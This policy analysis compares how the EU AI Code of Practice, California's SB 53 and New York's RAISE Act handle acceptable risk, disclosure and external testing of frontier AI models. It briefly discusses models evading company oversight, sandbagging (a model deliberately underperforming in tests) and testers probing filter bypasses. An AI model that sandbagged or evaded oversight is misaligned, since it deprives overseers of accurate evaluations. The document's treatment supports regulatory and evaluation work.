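SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have let somebody other than the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it covered. It would also have banned them from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm.

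Reasonable care is an old idea in negligence law, meaning the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Some American judges explain it with a formula under which a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $5 million safeguard cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $10 million, so a careful company would pay for it. If the safeguard cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving would be $1 million, and the company could leave it out. The company does not write this standard itself, but applying the formula requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for disasters caused by AI models.

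Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He asked for more empirical evidence and wrote that regulation should not needlessly hold back innovation.

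These objections are to which models the bill covered and to whether the evidence was good enough to justify strict rules, rather than to reasonable care itself. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors".

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the idea that the dangers were speculative. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill, and that the question was whether large models should make it easier for them to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the veto message point by point on his blog thezvi, thought that Newsom had exaggerated the burden. Mowshowitz argued that the "safeguards and policies" the bill demanded mostly meant having a policy, disclosing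 it and following it. His description fits much of the bill, and also the law that Newsom signed a year later, but it understates the bill's ban on unreasonable risk, which would have applied whatever a company's policy said.

SB 53 also seems inconsistent with the veto message in another way. Like the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, it selects models by computing power and ignores whether they are used in high-risk settings. If those flaws justified a veto in 2024, they should have been a problem in 2025. The best defense of Newsom is that covering the wrong models matters less when the duties are lighter. Applying a reporting duty to the wrong models produces some unnecessary reports, whereas a ban keeps useful products off the market. The reports may also supply some of the evidence he found missing.

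The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further and prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment of March 2026 removed the ban. Governor Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity fits the ban well. A company about to release a model would have had no numerical threshold, official test or past case to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. If a disaster followed, a court would have judged the decision in hindsight, when almost any risk looks unreasonable.

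But legislators could have made the limit more specific instead of removing it. They could have listed tests that a company must pass, given DIGIT the power to set limits, or protected companies that followed a recognized standard. The final law is more precise about what a developer must publish but gives no guidance on how much risk is too much.

The statutes' opening findings retain a trace of the old duty. California's legislature wrote that transparency was its aim, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee. New York's findings repeat the sentence almost word for word. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they don't impose a duty. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and New York's act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. The victim of a careless developer may be able to sue, but generally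 only after the harm, whereas the deployment ban applied before release.

### Whether "acceptable" is a standard

Of the rules that remain, the Code's seems closest to those bans, since it too forbids release when the risk is too high. How close it is depends on what "acceptable" means. The word could set a standard that a developer can fail to meet even after an honest and thorough assessment, or it could require only that the developer explain why it considers the risk acceptable.

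There is a good case for reading it as a standard. The signatory must justify how its criteria *ensure* that the risks are acceptable, and must put safeguards in place to ensure this. These requirements would have little effect if a risk became acceptable whenever the signatory said so. A company could then set its tier at 95% of novices, measure 60%, and release a model that gives most beginners real help with a weapon. The Code also provides grounds for rejecting such a tier, because a tier must be "appropriate" for assessing and mitigating the risk, and signatories have agreed to interpret the text in light of that purpose. The AI Office can disagree with a signatory's conclusion, so the signatory's view need not be final.

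The opposite reading, that the text sets no level of acceptable risk, relies on what it leaves out. The glossary defines dozens of terms, including "appropriate" and "best practice", but not "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as criteria in the framework "that Signatories use to decide" whether the risks are acceptable, so the decision remains with the signatory. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept among themselves as best. An official who thinks a risk is too high can cite industry practice and the state of the art in research, but neither states how much danger the public should bear. The text also allows signatories to describe the risk as "moderate" without saying more, which the drafters would hardly have allowed if they had meant to set a level.

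The second reading seems closer to the truth, though the duty to justify is demanding because a signatory's reasoning has to meet standards that the signatory did not write. The AI Office could reject the 95% tier as unsuited to its purpose, and it could reject the 10-point margin using the company's own data. It would have far more trouble with two companies that both reason carefully but tolerate different levels of risk. If one accepted a yearly chance of one in a thousand of contributing to a deadly outbreak and the other accepted one in a hundred thousand, the first would be tolerating a hundred times as much risk, but the Code provides no way to determine which company is wrong.

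Fixing the criteria before the test results come in constrains providers somewhat. CSET notes that providers set their own acceptable level of risk, but that criteria set in advance make it harder for them to change that level when a release is near. A signatory can still revise its framework, but it must record how and why in a changelog, and the AI Office receives the new version. This makes it easier to catch a company that lowers its standards under commercial pressure, but does nothing about one whose standards were low from the start.

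A framework can also cover everything on the list and still be inadequate. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that the framework might not fully comply with either, and said it did not believe the framework reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Regulators could close some of the gap by publishing their own limits. AI Frontiers accepts that this would make companies' decisions more consistent, but argues that such limits are hard to define for every risk while the methods are so new. That difficulty is a reason to start with the risks that testers understand best, rather than leave every limit to the companies. In a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code asked for regular reviews of it and for continuing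 guidance from the AI Office on how to comply. That guidance could, for example, give a maximum success rate for novices on a named laboratory task. A signatory that wanted a higher figure would then have to explain why the official one was wrong.

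## What developers must write down, and who may read it

Developers make the first judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and other people can question it only if they can see the reasoning behind it. A signatory of the Code sends a long, unredacted account only to the AI Office. Under the state laws, a large developer publishes a much shorter account and sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

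| | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk processes, tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts | Ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Report at release | Model Report, due by release; up to 15 business days later in some cases | Transparency report, due by release | Same as SB 53 |
| Internal use | No separate report; Model Report describes how the company uses the model | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT agrees to |
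| Updates | Framework assessment at least every 12 months; Model Report every six months for the most capable models, sooner if its justification weakens | Framework review every year; 30 days to publish a material change; new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model | Same as SB 53 |
| Redactions | None in the AI Office's copy, unless national security law requires them in a Model Report | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same as SB 53 |
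| Retention | 10 years for technical documentation; 5 years for incident records | 5 years for redacted passages | Same as SB 53 |
| Reader | AI Office; the public in some cases gets a summary | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public; DIGIT for internal use |

The Code's column applies only to signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must give the AI Office evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but it does not have to submit a Model Report in this form.

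Anyone can check whether a company has published the two public state documents by looking at its website. In the EU, only the AI Office can be sure whether a signatory has delivered a Model Report. The Code doesn't require signatories to announce delivery, so a journalist would have to ask.

### The frameworks

Samwald and colleagues call for a "high-level description" of a signatory's processes, but the required contents are fairly demanding. A signatory must set out its risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, when in a model's life it will run quick extra tests, and who in the company is responsible for each part of the work. It must also say whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over its decisions to proceed.

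In the framework, the signatory must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far, and explain its assumptions. Few other statements in a framework can be tested so directly against events. If a signatory wrote in 2026 that it expected to reach the next biological tier in 2029, and then reached it in 2027, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt its other estimates.

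The signatory must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. Every year, or sooner if something has gone wrong, the signatory must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must list each failure to follow the framework and give the reasons.

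That record of failures would be very useful to a regulator, but Measure 1.4 requires signatories to hand over only the framework and its updates. The AI Office would probably have to ask for the assessment. Measure 10.1 gives it a basis for doing so by requiring signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show them to the Office on request.

In California and New York, the framework is public. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten topics that it must cover, here in shortened form:

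1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
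7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries all this out;
10. managing the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

A careful reader can check in an afternoon whether a framework addresses all ten topics, unless redactions get in the way, but she can't tell whether the security measures described under the seventh topic exist. The sixth topic also gives the developer some control over when it must publish a new transparency report, because a substantially modified model needs one and the developer writes the first definition of "substantially modified".

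The state laws give developers longer to disclose changes than the Code does. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, while a Code signatory must give the AI Office its new framework within five business days of approving it. Suppose a company raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March that would have exceeded the old threshold, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It has met the states' deadline, but for most of the month the public has been judging the release by a framework the company had already changed. The state could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another, but this is not explicit in either statute.

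### The Model Report

Signatories present most of their evidence in the Model Report. The report first describes the model's architecture, training, abilities and versions, and how people use it or are likely to use it. Signatories must also provide the principles the model should follow, the subjects on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

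The signatory must also justify its decision to proceed, state its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The list of conditions helps officials tell, after a model's release, when its report needs updating. Suppose a signatory has argued that its model's biological risk is acceptable as long as nobody has a reliable way around its filters. If a researcher later publishes one, the argument no longer holds, and the signatory must update its report within a reasonable time. An official who follows the research can then ask for the update without knowing what happens inside the company.

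The report must then include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so a company can't leave out an alarming one. For each test, the signatory describes the tasks, the scoring, how the scores compare with people's (where that makes sense), and how its testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities without them, so that an official can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

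An evaluation score depends on how the answers were graded, so the signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samwald and colleagues say the samples are meant "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the results. If a company reports that only 22% of novices succeeded at a laboratory task, the samples might show that the graders failed people over a trivial slip in the last step, which would give the official reason to think that 22% is too low.

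Five samples are enough to show what a test was like, but not to audit it. Suppose the graders marked 10% of the outputs wrongly. The chance that at least one of the errors turns up in a random sample of five is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

so the official would more often than not see nothing wrong. With 50 samples, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The Code anticipates this problem, because the signatory must provide a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if the AI Office asks. The signatory still draws the samples, however, so the Office has to trust that they are random.

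Signatories must also attach any available reports from independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent external evaluator took part in the model evaluations, the signatory must explain why the Code permitted this. In the same report, the signatory outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and tells the AI Office about any wider changes that affect risk, such as a new technique that makes training much cheaper. Knowing about these changes could also help the Office with other companies' models.

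The AI Office should get the report by the time the model goes on the market. It gets the full text, except for redactions that national security law requires. Small and medium-sized signatories may give less detail. Developers can release the model without waiting for the Office to read or approve the report.

As an exception, a signatory may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the information about the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the test results. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office receives those results.

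After release, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A serious incident, a near miss, or new tools that extend what the model can do could all have this effect. If the signatory deliberately modifies the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the modified version.

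The signatory must provide an update on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if there has been no obvious problem. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will put a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. Each update must include a changelog so the Office can see how the signatory's argument has changed.

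The signatory must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations (including their results) and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If a disaster happened in 2034, investigators could still use these records to ask what the developer had known in 2026.

### What the public gets in Europe

The public has a much weaker claim to this material. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Model Report summaries must describe assessment results and mitigations at a high level. The measure sets no deadline, and signatories needn't publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

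It is hard to establish when a public summary is "necessary". A signatory could argue that the summary would add nothing to the control of the risk because the AI Office already has the full report. A researcher could answer that outsiders often find flaws that companies and officials have missed, and can only look for them if they know what the company has tested. The researcher has the better argument, at least for the most capable models, since the Code directs signatories to support independent scientific study of them. But the signatory first decides whether a summary is necessary, and an outsider can't easily show that an unpublished one was.

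For the largest companies, the question may not matter much in practice. California requires a large developer that releases the same model there to publish its framework and a transparency report, which Europeans can read online. Europeans may therefore learn more about these models from disclosures required by California law than from those required by EU law.

### The transparency report

California and New York require every frontier developer to publish seven facts when it releases a model: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page, and it reveals almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

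A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. Neither statute defines "summary". A paragraph might be enough for a simple assessment, but a developer could try to write only a paragraph for a complicated one too.

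Developers have for years published "system cards" or "model cards", which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. A card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report, so the company doesn't have to write a separate document. This keeps compliance costs low, but the required statements may be scattered through a very long text written for several other purposes, so checking for them takes patience even though the statutory list is short.

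Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so a reader can learn, for example, that a threshold exists and roughly why it is hidden. They must also keep the redacted information for five years.

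Summaries create a larger gap than redactions. If a company runs ten tests and describes seven, it hasn't redacted anything, so the duty to explain redactions doesn't apply. The rule against materially misleading statements might cover a serious omission, but someone would first have to learn about the other three tests. The five-year retention rule in both statutes also covers only the information a developer redacts from a published document, not the test data behind a summary.

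### Confidential summaries of internal use

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, and no transparency report is due until then. Both states therefore require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) helps explain why lawmakers wanted these summaries. Because of the model's hacking abilities, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards even for internal use. The company encrypted the model's files, monitored its work continuously and let only some staff use it at first.

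By default, developers must submit a summary every three months. In California, a developer may instead follow "another reasonable schedule" that it sets and sends in writing to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the developer must request a different schedule, and DIGIT must agree to it. If a company told both states that it would report once a year, California's office would have to show that a year was unreasonable, while in New York the company would have to keep reporting every three months until DIGIT accepted the change.

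Few people will read these summaries, because California must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, New York must limit it to authorized staff, and both laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. The New York State Senate's text seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, though a journalist might challenge it.

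New York also lets DIGIT pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general. California's statute expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, so California officials have less explicit permission to share them.

Even so, the states go further than the EU on this point, since the AI Office may receive no report on a model that never leaves the company. Under the state laws, an official would receive the company's summary of any assessment it had made, but not the assessment itself. She could therefore carry out the filing check and some of the content check, but not the truth check.

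### One risk in the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its treatment of biological and chemical risk is a good example for comparing a transparency report with a Model Report, because it contains a clear conclusion supported by numbers.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for this risk. A model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical.

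For the High level, the company ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on how well experts do. It also counted the model's refusals as correct answers in a second, "refusal-adjusted" score, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Results from three of the tests were as follows:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score |
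|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| 60 questions on unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

Astra was above the threshold in three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. OpenAI added that two of those tests may be saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the results to provide much information, and that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion. For the Critical level, OpenAI used a new set of four biological design tests, and Astra exceeded the threshold in none of them.

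These statements satisfy much of what SB 53 requires. They address a risk the statute lists, expert-level help with a biological weapon. The card describes the assessments, gives results, refers to external testing, and records the decision to keep the safeguards for High models in place. OpenAI could have disclosed considerably less and still argued that it had provided a summary.

OpenAI has also signed the Code, so when it puts a model of this kind on the EU market, its Model Report must cover the same points in more depth, whether or not the public card does.

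| What OpenAI published | SB 53 item | What a Model Report must contain on the same point |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is High, not Critical | Summary of the assessment | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, and when that argument would fail |
| Scores and expert thresholds | Summary of the results | All relevant results, the scoring and elicitation methods, and at least five random samples from each test |
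| Reference to external testing | Extent of third-party involvement | Available reports from independent external evaluators, the access they had, and why the company chose them |
| High safeguards stay in place | Other steps under the framework | Every safety mitigation, how it withstands attack, and its limitations |

The 60-question test shows why the samples matter. A score of 63.33% means 38 correct answers, 90% means 54, and the threshold is 48. The model refused or only partly answered the 16 questions that make up the difference, so whether Astra passes depends on how those are counted. On the other two tests in the table, the treatment of refusals does not change the result.

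OpenAI chose the cautious treatment here and says so. A company that wanted a lower rating could have left the refusals out, and a reader who saw only the raw score would have thought the model fell well short. A random sample of five answers would contain one or two of the disputed ones on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none. An official who wanted to know whether the model had knowledge that its refusals concealed would need to ask for more than such a sample.

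The decision that Astra isn't Critical matters more, because a Critical rating would require stronger safeguards, but it is harder to check. In all four design tests, the model makes predictions, such as how well variants of a virus's outer shell will package DNA or which mutations will appear in an evolving population of bacterial viruses. OpenAI chose these tests because it believes designing new pathogens is one of the main obstacles for an expert attacker. That is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. A Model Report would at least have to explain how the signatory modeled the risk, which would give the AI Office an argument to examine.

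OpenAI also warns that its evaluations set only a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. SB 53 requires nothing further of a developer that has disclosed this, but the Code requires the developer to set a safety margin that accounts for the possible underestimate and to justify the margin's size.

Public documents can also contain honest mistakes. The card's changelog records that on 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The error did not involve biological weapons, and OpenAI deserves credit for correcting it publicly. But the wrong figures had been online for almost three weeks, and readers can't tell from a published percentage alone whether it is correct.

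Developers rate some risks in words, without giving a percentage. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers learn the direction of the change and the reason for it, but not whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

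### How published documents compare with the rules

Before the Code was final, Stelling, Yang and other outside researchers searched leading companies' public documents for passages that matched each Safety and Security measure in its third draft. Their paper, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), reports relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures under the draft's 16 Safety and Security commitments.

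That result weakens the complaint that the Code invented strange new burdens, since several companies had already described similar practices voluntarily. It doesn't show that the companies comply. Stelling and colleagues say they did not intend to measure legal compliance, and a matching quotation shows only that a company has written about a subject. Of the four checks, the study carries out part of the content check, using a draft that later changed.

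*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied a stricter standard, grading the quality of what developers had written, and gave them low scores for defining risk tolerances. The two findings are compatible because a framework can address every required subject without committing the company to anything specific. Compliance with the state laws depends mostly on whether the framework addresses each subject.

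A company subject to both regimes can write one framework for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which takes this approach, has sections on Model Reports, monitoring after release and a healthy risk culture, none of which is among the ten state topics. If companies do the same, the frameworks they publish in California may contain more than the state requires.

### The case for disclosure

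After his veto, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the group recommended stronger transparency and disclosure duties, and SB 53 puts parts of its advice into law.

In its findings, the legislature reasons that companies research the effects of their own technology, and that the public would have more reason to trust them if it could see more of the results. It adds that transparency can improve accountability and competition, and that policymakers need a "robust and transparent evidence environment" to protect consumers, draw on the industry's expertise and recognize which safety practices work best. This argument is attractive when nobody knows the right limit for a risk. A limit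 fixed in 2025 might easily have been wrong, whereas a disclosure rule produces information that can help the legislature choose a better one later.

Legislators also had a reason to make disclosure compulsory. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but according to the findings, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes an awkward test result risks criticism that a silent competitor avoids. A legal duty reduces the advantage of staying silent and gives employees and journalists a fixed text to compare with what the company does.

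The findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute mainly makes reporting mandatory. It sets the topics and lets each developer choose its own tests, thresholds and format. One company's "High" may not mean the same as another's, so a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous by comparing two transparency reports.

A more basic objection is that nobody can verify a summary without the underlying data. If a company reports that its model fell below a threshold, a reader can check that the statement is there and fits with the framework, but not whether the testers tried hard enough, the graders were fair, or the company ran a second test with a worse result. Disclosure then depends on the company's honesty and its fear of getting caught. Apparently for this reason, the Code requires samples that officials can interpret for themselves.

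The Working Group also recommended third-party assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53. That version required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law adopted most of the group's advice on publishing but does not require audits, which leaves out an important part of its advice on checking. Developers must describe how they use third parties and how far they involved them, but a developer that involved none can apparently comply by saying so.

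Publishing all the underlying data would be a poor remedy. Transcripts of a model helping with a dangerous virus could help an attacker as much as a researcher. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. OpenAI says it has never published its 60 questions on practical knowledge and therefore treats them as uncontaminated.

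A better solution is for developers to publish the summary and give the data to an official in confidence. This is roughly what happens when a signatory also releases its model in California, and it lets the AI Office compare the public account with the private one. The European Commission, through the AI Office, chairs a Signatory Taskforce that is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on common formats for test results.

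New York could move in the same direction without a new statute. The act expressly says that DIGIT may consider rules making developers send in their frameworks, and DIGIT could plausibly ask for test results and random samples too. It would first have to settle how to keep those results and samples secret, because the act's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but doesn't mention the evidence behind a transparency report.

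## How tests must be done, and who besides the developer does them

Accurate figures in a developer's report can still mislead if the test behind them was too easy or kept the model from showing what it can do. The Code therefore sets quality rules for a signatory's tests and usually requires an independent external evaluator to test the model too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do neither. Illinois and California have since passed laws on outside auditors, and two of the largest developers have voluntarily begun to let evaluators inside the company.

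### The Code's rules for a good test

Appendix 3 of the Code applies when a signatory carries out a full assessment of a model's systemic risks, which it must do at least before putting the model on the market. The quick checks it runs during training needn't meet the same standard. Samwald and colleagues ask for "high scientific and technical rigour", which they divide into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They also ask for thorough *elicitation*, technical work to bring out as much of a model's capability as possible.

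A hypothetical test shows how an official could check each rule from a company's records. A signatory gives its model 100 hacking tasks that each require breaking into a practice computer. The model succeeds at 30. The company's risk tier starts at a 35% success rate, so the model appears to be below it.

*Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test's own setting. The official reads the logs and finds that in 20 of the 70 failures, the practice computer crashed before the model had finished. Those runs reveal little about the model's ability, and without them the result is

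30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%

which is above the tier. The Code anticipates this kind of error, since it requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower a score artificially. An official could also ask whether the sample was large enough and whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

*External validity* means that the results are a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A signatory can support this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. The official might learn that all 100 targets were single, unmonitored machines, whereas a bank has thousands of connected machines and a security team. The 37.5% could be too high, because no defender interrupted the model, or too low, because a large network offers more ways in. The official can see from the records how the test differs from the bank,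 but not how much that difference distorts the score.

*Reproducibility* requires that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. If an independent laboratory repeated the original test with the company's code and settings, a score of 28 or 33 would be unremarkable. A score of 50 would suggest that the company had left something out of its description, or that the result depended on a detail nobody had noticed.

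The elicitation rule has two minimum requirements. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and they must give it the tools and surrounding software that it is likely to have in ordinary use. Suppose the company's scenario involves a criminal gang with months to spend, but the logs show a single attempt at each task. If the model has a 10% chance of breaking into a particular machine on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

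1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The gang would get far more out of the model than the testers did. The Code's security rules describe a comparable group of attackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An official could compare the test logs with that description, but the signatory writes the scenario and may have had a weaker attacker in mind.

Signatories must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. If a signatory relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, its testers must attack those safeguards, for example by looking for prompts that get around a filter or by retraining the model to stop refusing requests.

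The Code requires tests and elicitation to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary places ahead of common industry practice. A method that met this standard in 2025 might therefore not meet it in 2027. But an official would have to show what the state of the art was on the day of the test, and developers know more about that than almost anyone else.

### When an outsider must test the model

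For each systemic risk, the signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies. The external tests must meet the standard in Appendix 3. An evaluator who tests only a model's hacking ability, for example, doesn't satisfy the requirement for biological weapons.

The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they have to see. They must also be independent. The Code's definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the developer but doesn't specify whether an evaluator may accept a fee. A small nonprofit that got most of its income from one developer would clearly have trouble qualifying, but a large consultancy might pass if the fee were a tiny part of its income, even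 if it had other reasons to please the developer.

Outside evaluators should get the same kind of access as the in-house team. Depending on the test, this can include the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), its raw scores for each possible next word, and the internal activity that produces them. It can also include the version with the fewest safeguards, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them. The evaluators should also receive relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power to repeat long runs. The signatory may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same test.

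The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, so a signatory that allowed five days wouldn't automatically be in breach. But it would have to explain how evaluators could design, debug, run and analyze the tests in that time. The contract and the evaluator's login records would show how much time the evaluator had.

A signatory can describe the evaluators' access in its Model Report or have the evaluators send that information directly to the AI Office. The Office should prefer the latter, since evaluators given only three days with a heavily filtered model would have little reason to overstate their access.

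After release, a separate rule requires the signatory to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them, and anyone can check whether it has done so. It may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they respect limits on matters such as user data. Its disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

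### The exception for similar models

Under the first exception, a signatory does not have to get outside tests of a model, or give evaluators free access to it after release, if the model is no more dangerous than one the signatory already understands. The signatory applies the exception separately to each systemic risk, and starts by choosing a *safe reference model*. That model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already sent to the AI Office. The signatory must know the reference model's design and abilities well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

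The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. On all relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. There is no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable ground to suspect one.

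The signatory must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Imagine that a company has fully assessed a model called Large and now wants to release a cheaper one called Small.

| Benchmark | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, first test | 62% | 58% |
| Hacking, second test | 47% | 47% |
| Virology | 51% | 56% |

Small meets the second condition for cyber offence, but it may not meet it for biological risk, where it is five points ahead. The company could argue that this is a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk, which the Code lets it disregard. If it can't justify that claim, outside evaluators must test Small's biological abilities but not its hacking.

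Suppose Small can work alone for twelve hours, while Large stops after one. Scores on short hacking tasks might not change, but a model that works for longer could plausibly carry out a longer attack, so Small probably fails the third condition for cyber offence too. An official can check the second condition by rerunning the benchmarks. The third is harder to check because it depends partly on which differences the company knows about, and a company that hasn't looked hard will know of few.

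Small gains might also add up over several releases. If a company treated a two-point gain as negligible and used each new model as the reference for the next, the fifth successor could score ten points above the original without any outside test. The Code's wording seems to prevent this, because it treats the skipped steps as part of the full assessment. A model that hasn't been through those steps hasn't completed the assessment and can't serve as a reference on that basis. But the text doesn't say this explicitly, and it would help if the AI Office confirmed it.

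A reference model can also lose its status, for example when researchers discover a serious flaw in it. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or complete the tests it skipped. The newer model may stay on the market in the meantime, unless its own risks have become unacceptable.

To use the exception, the signatory makes the safety comparison and justifies it in the Model Report, but no official has to accept the justification before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares developers' outside testing with the Code, therefore goes too far in describing the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

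### The exception for a failed search

A signatory may also go without outside tests if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and the signatory must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which should normally mean a wider safety margin.

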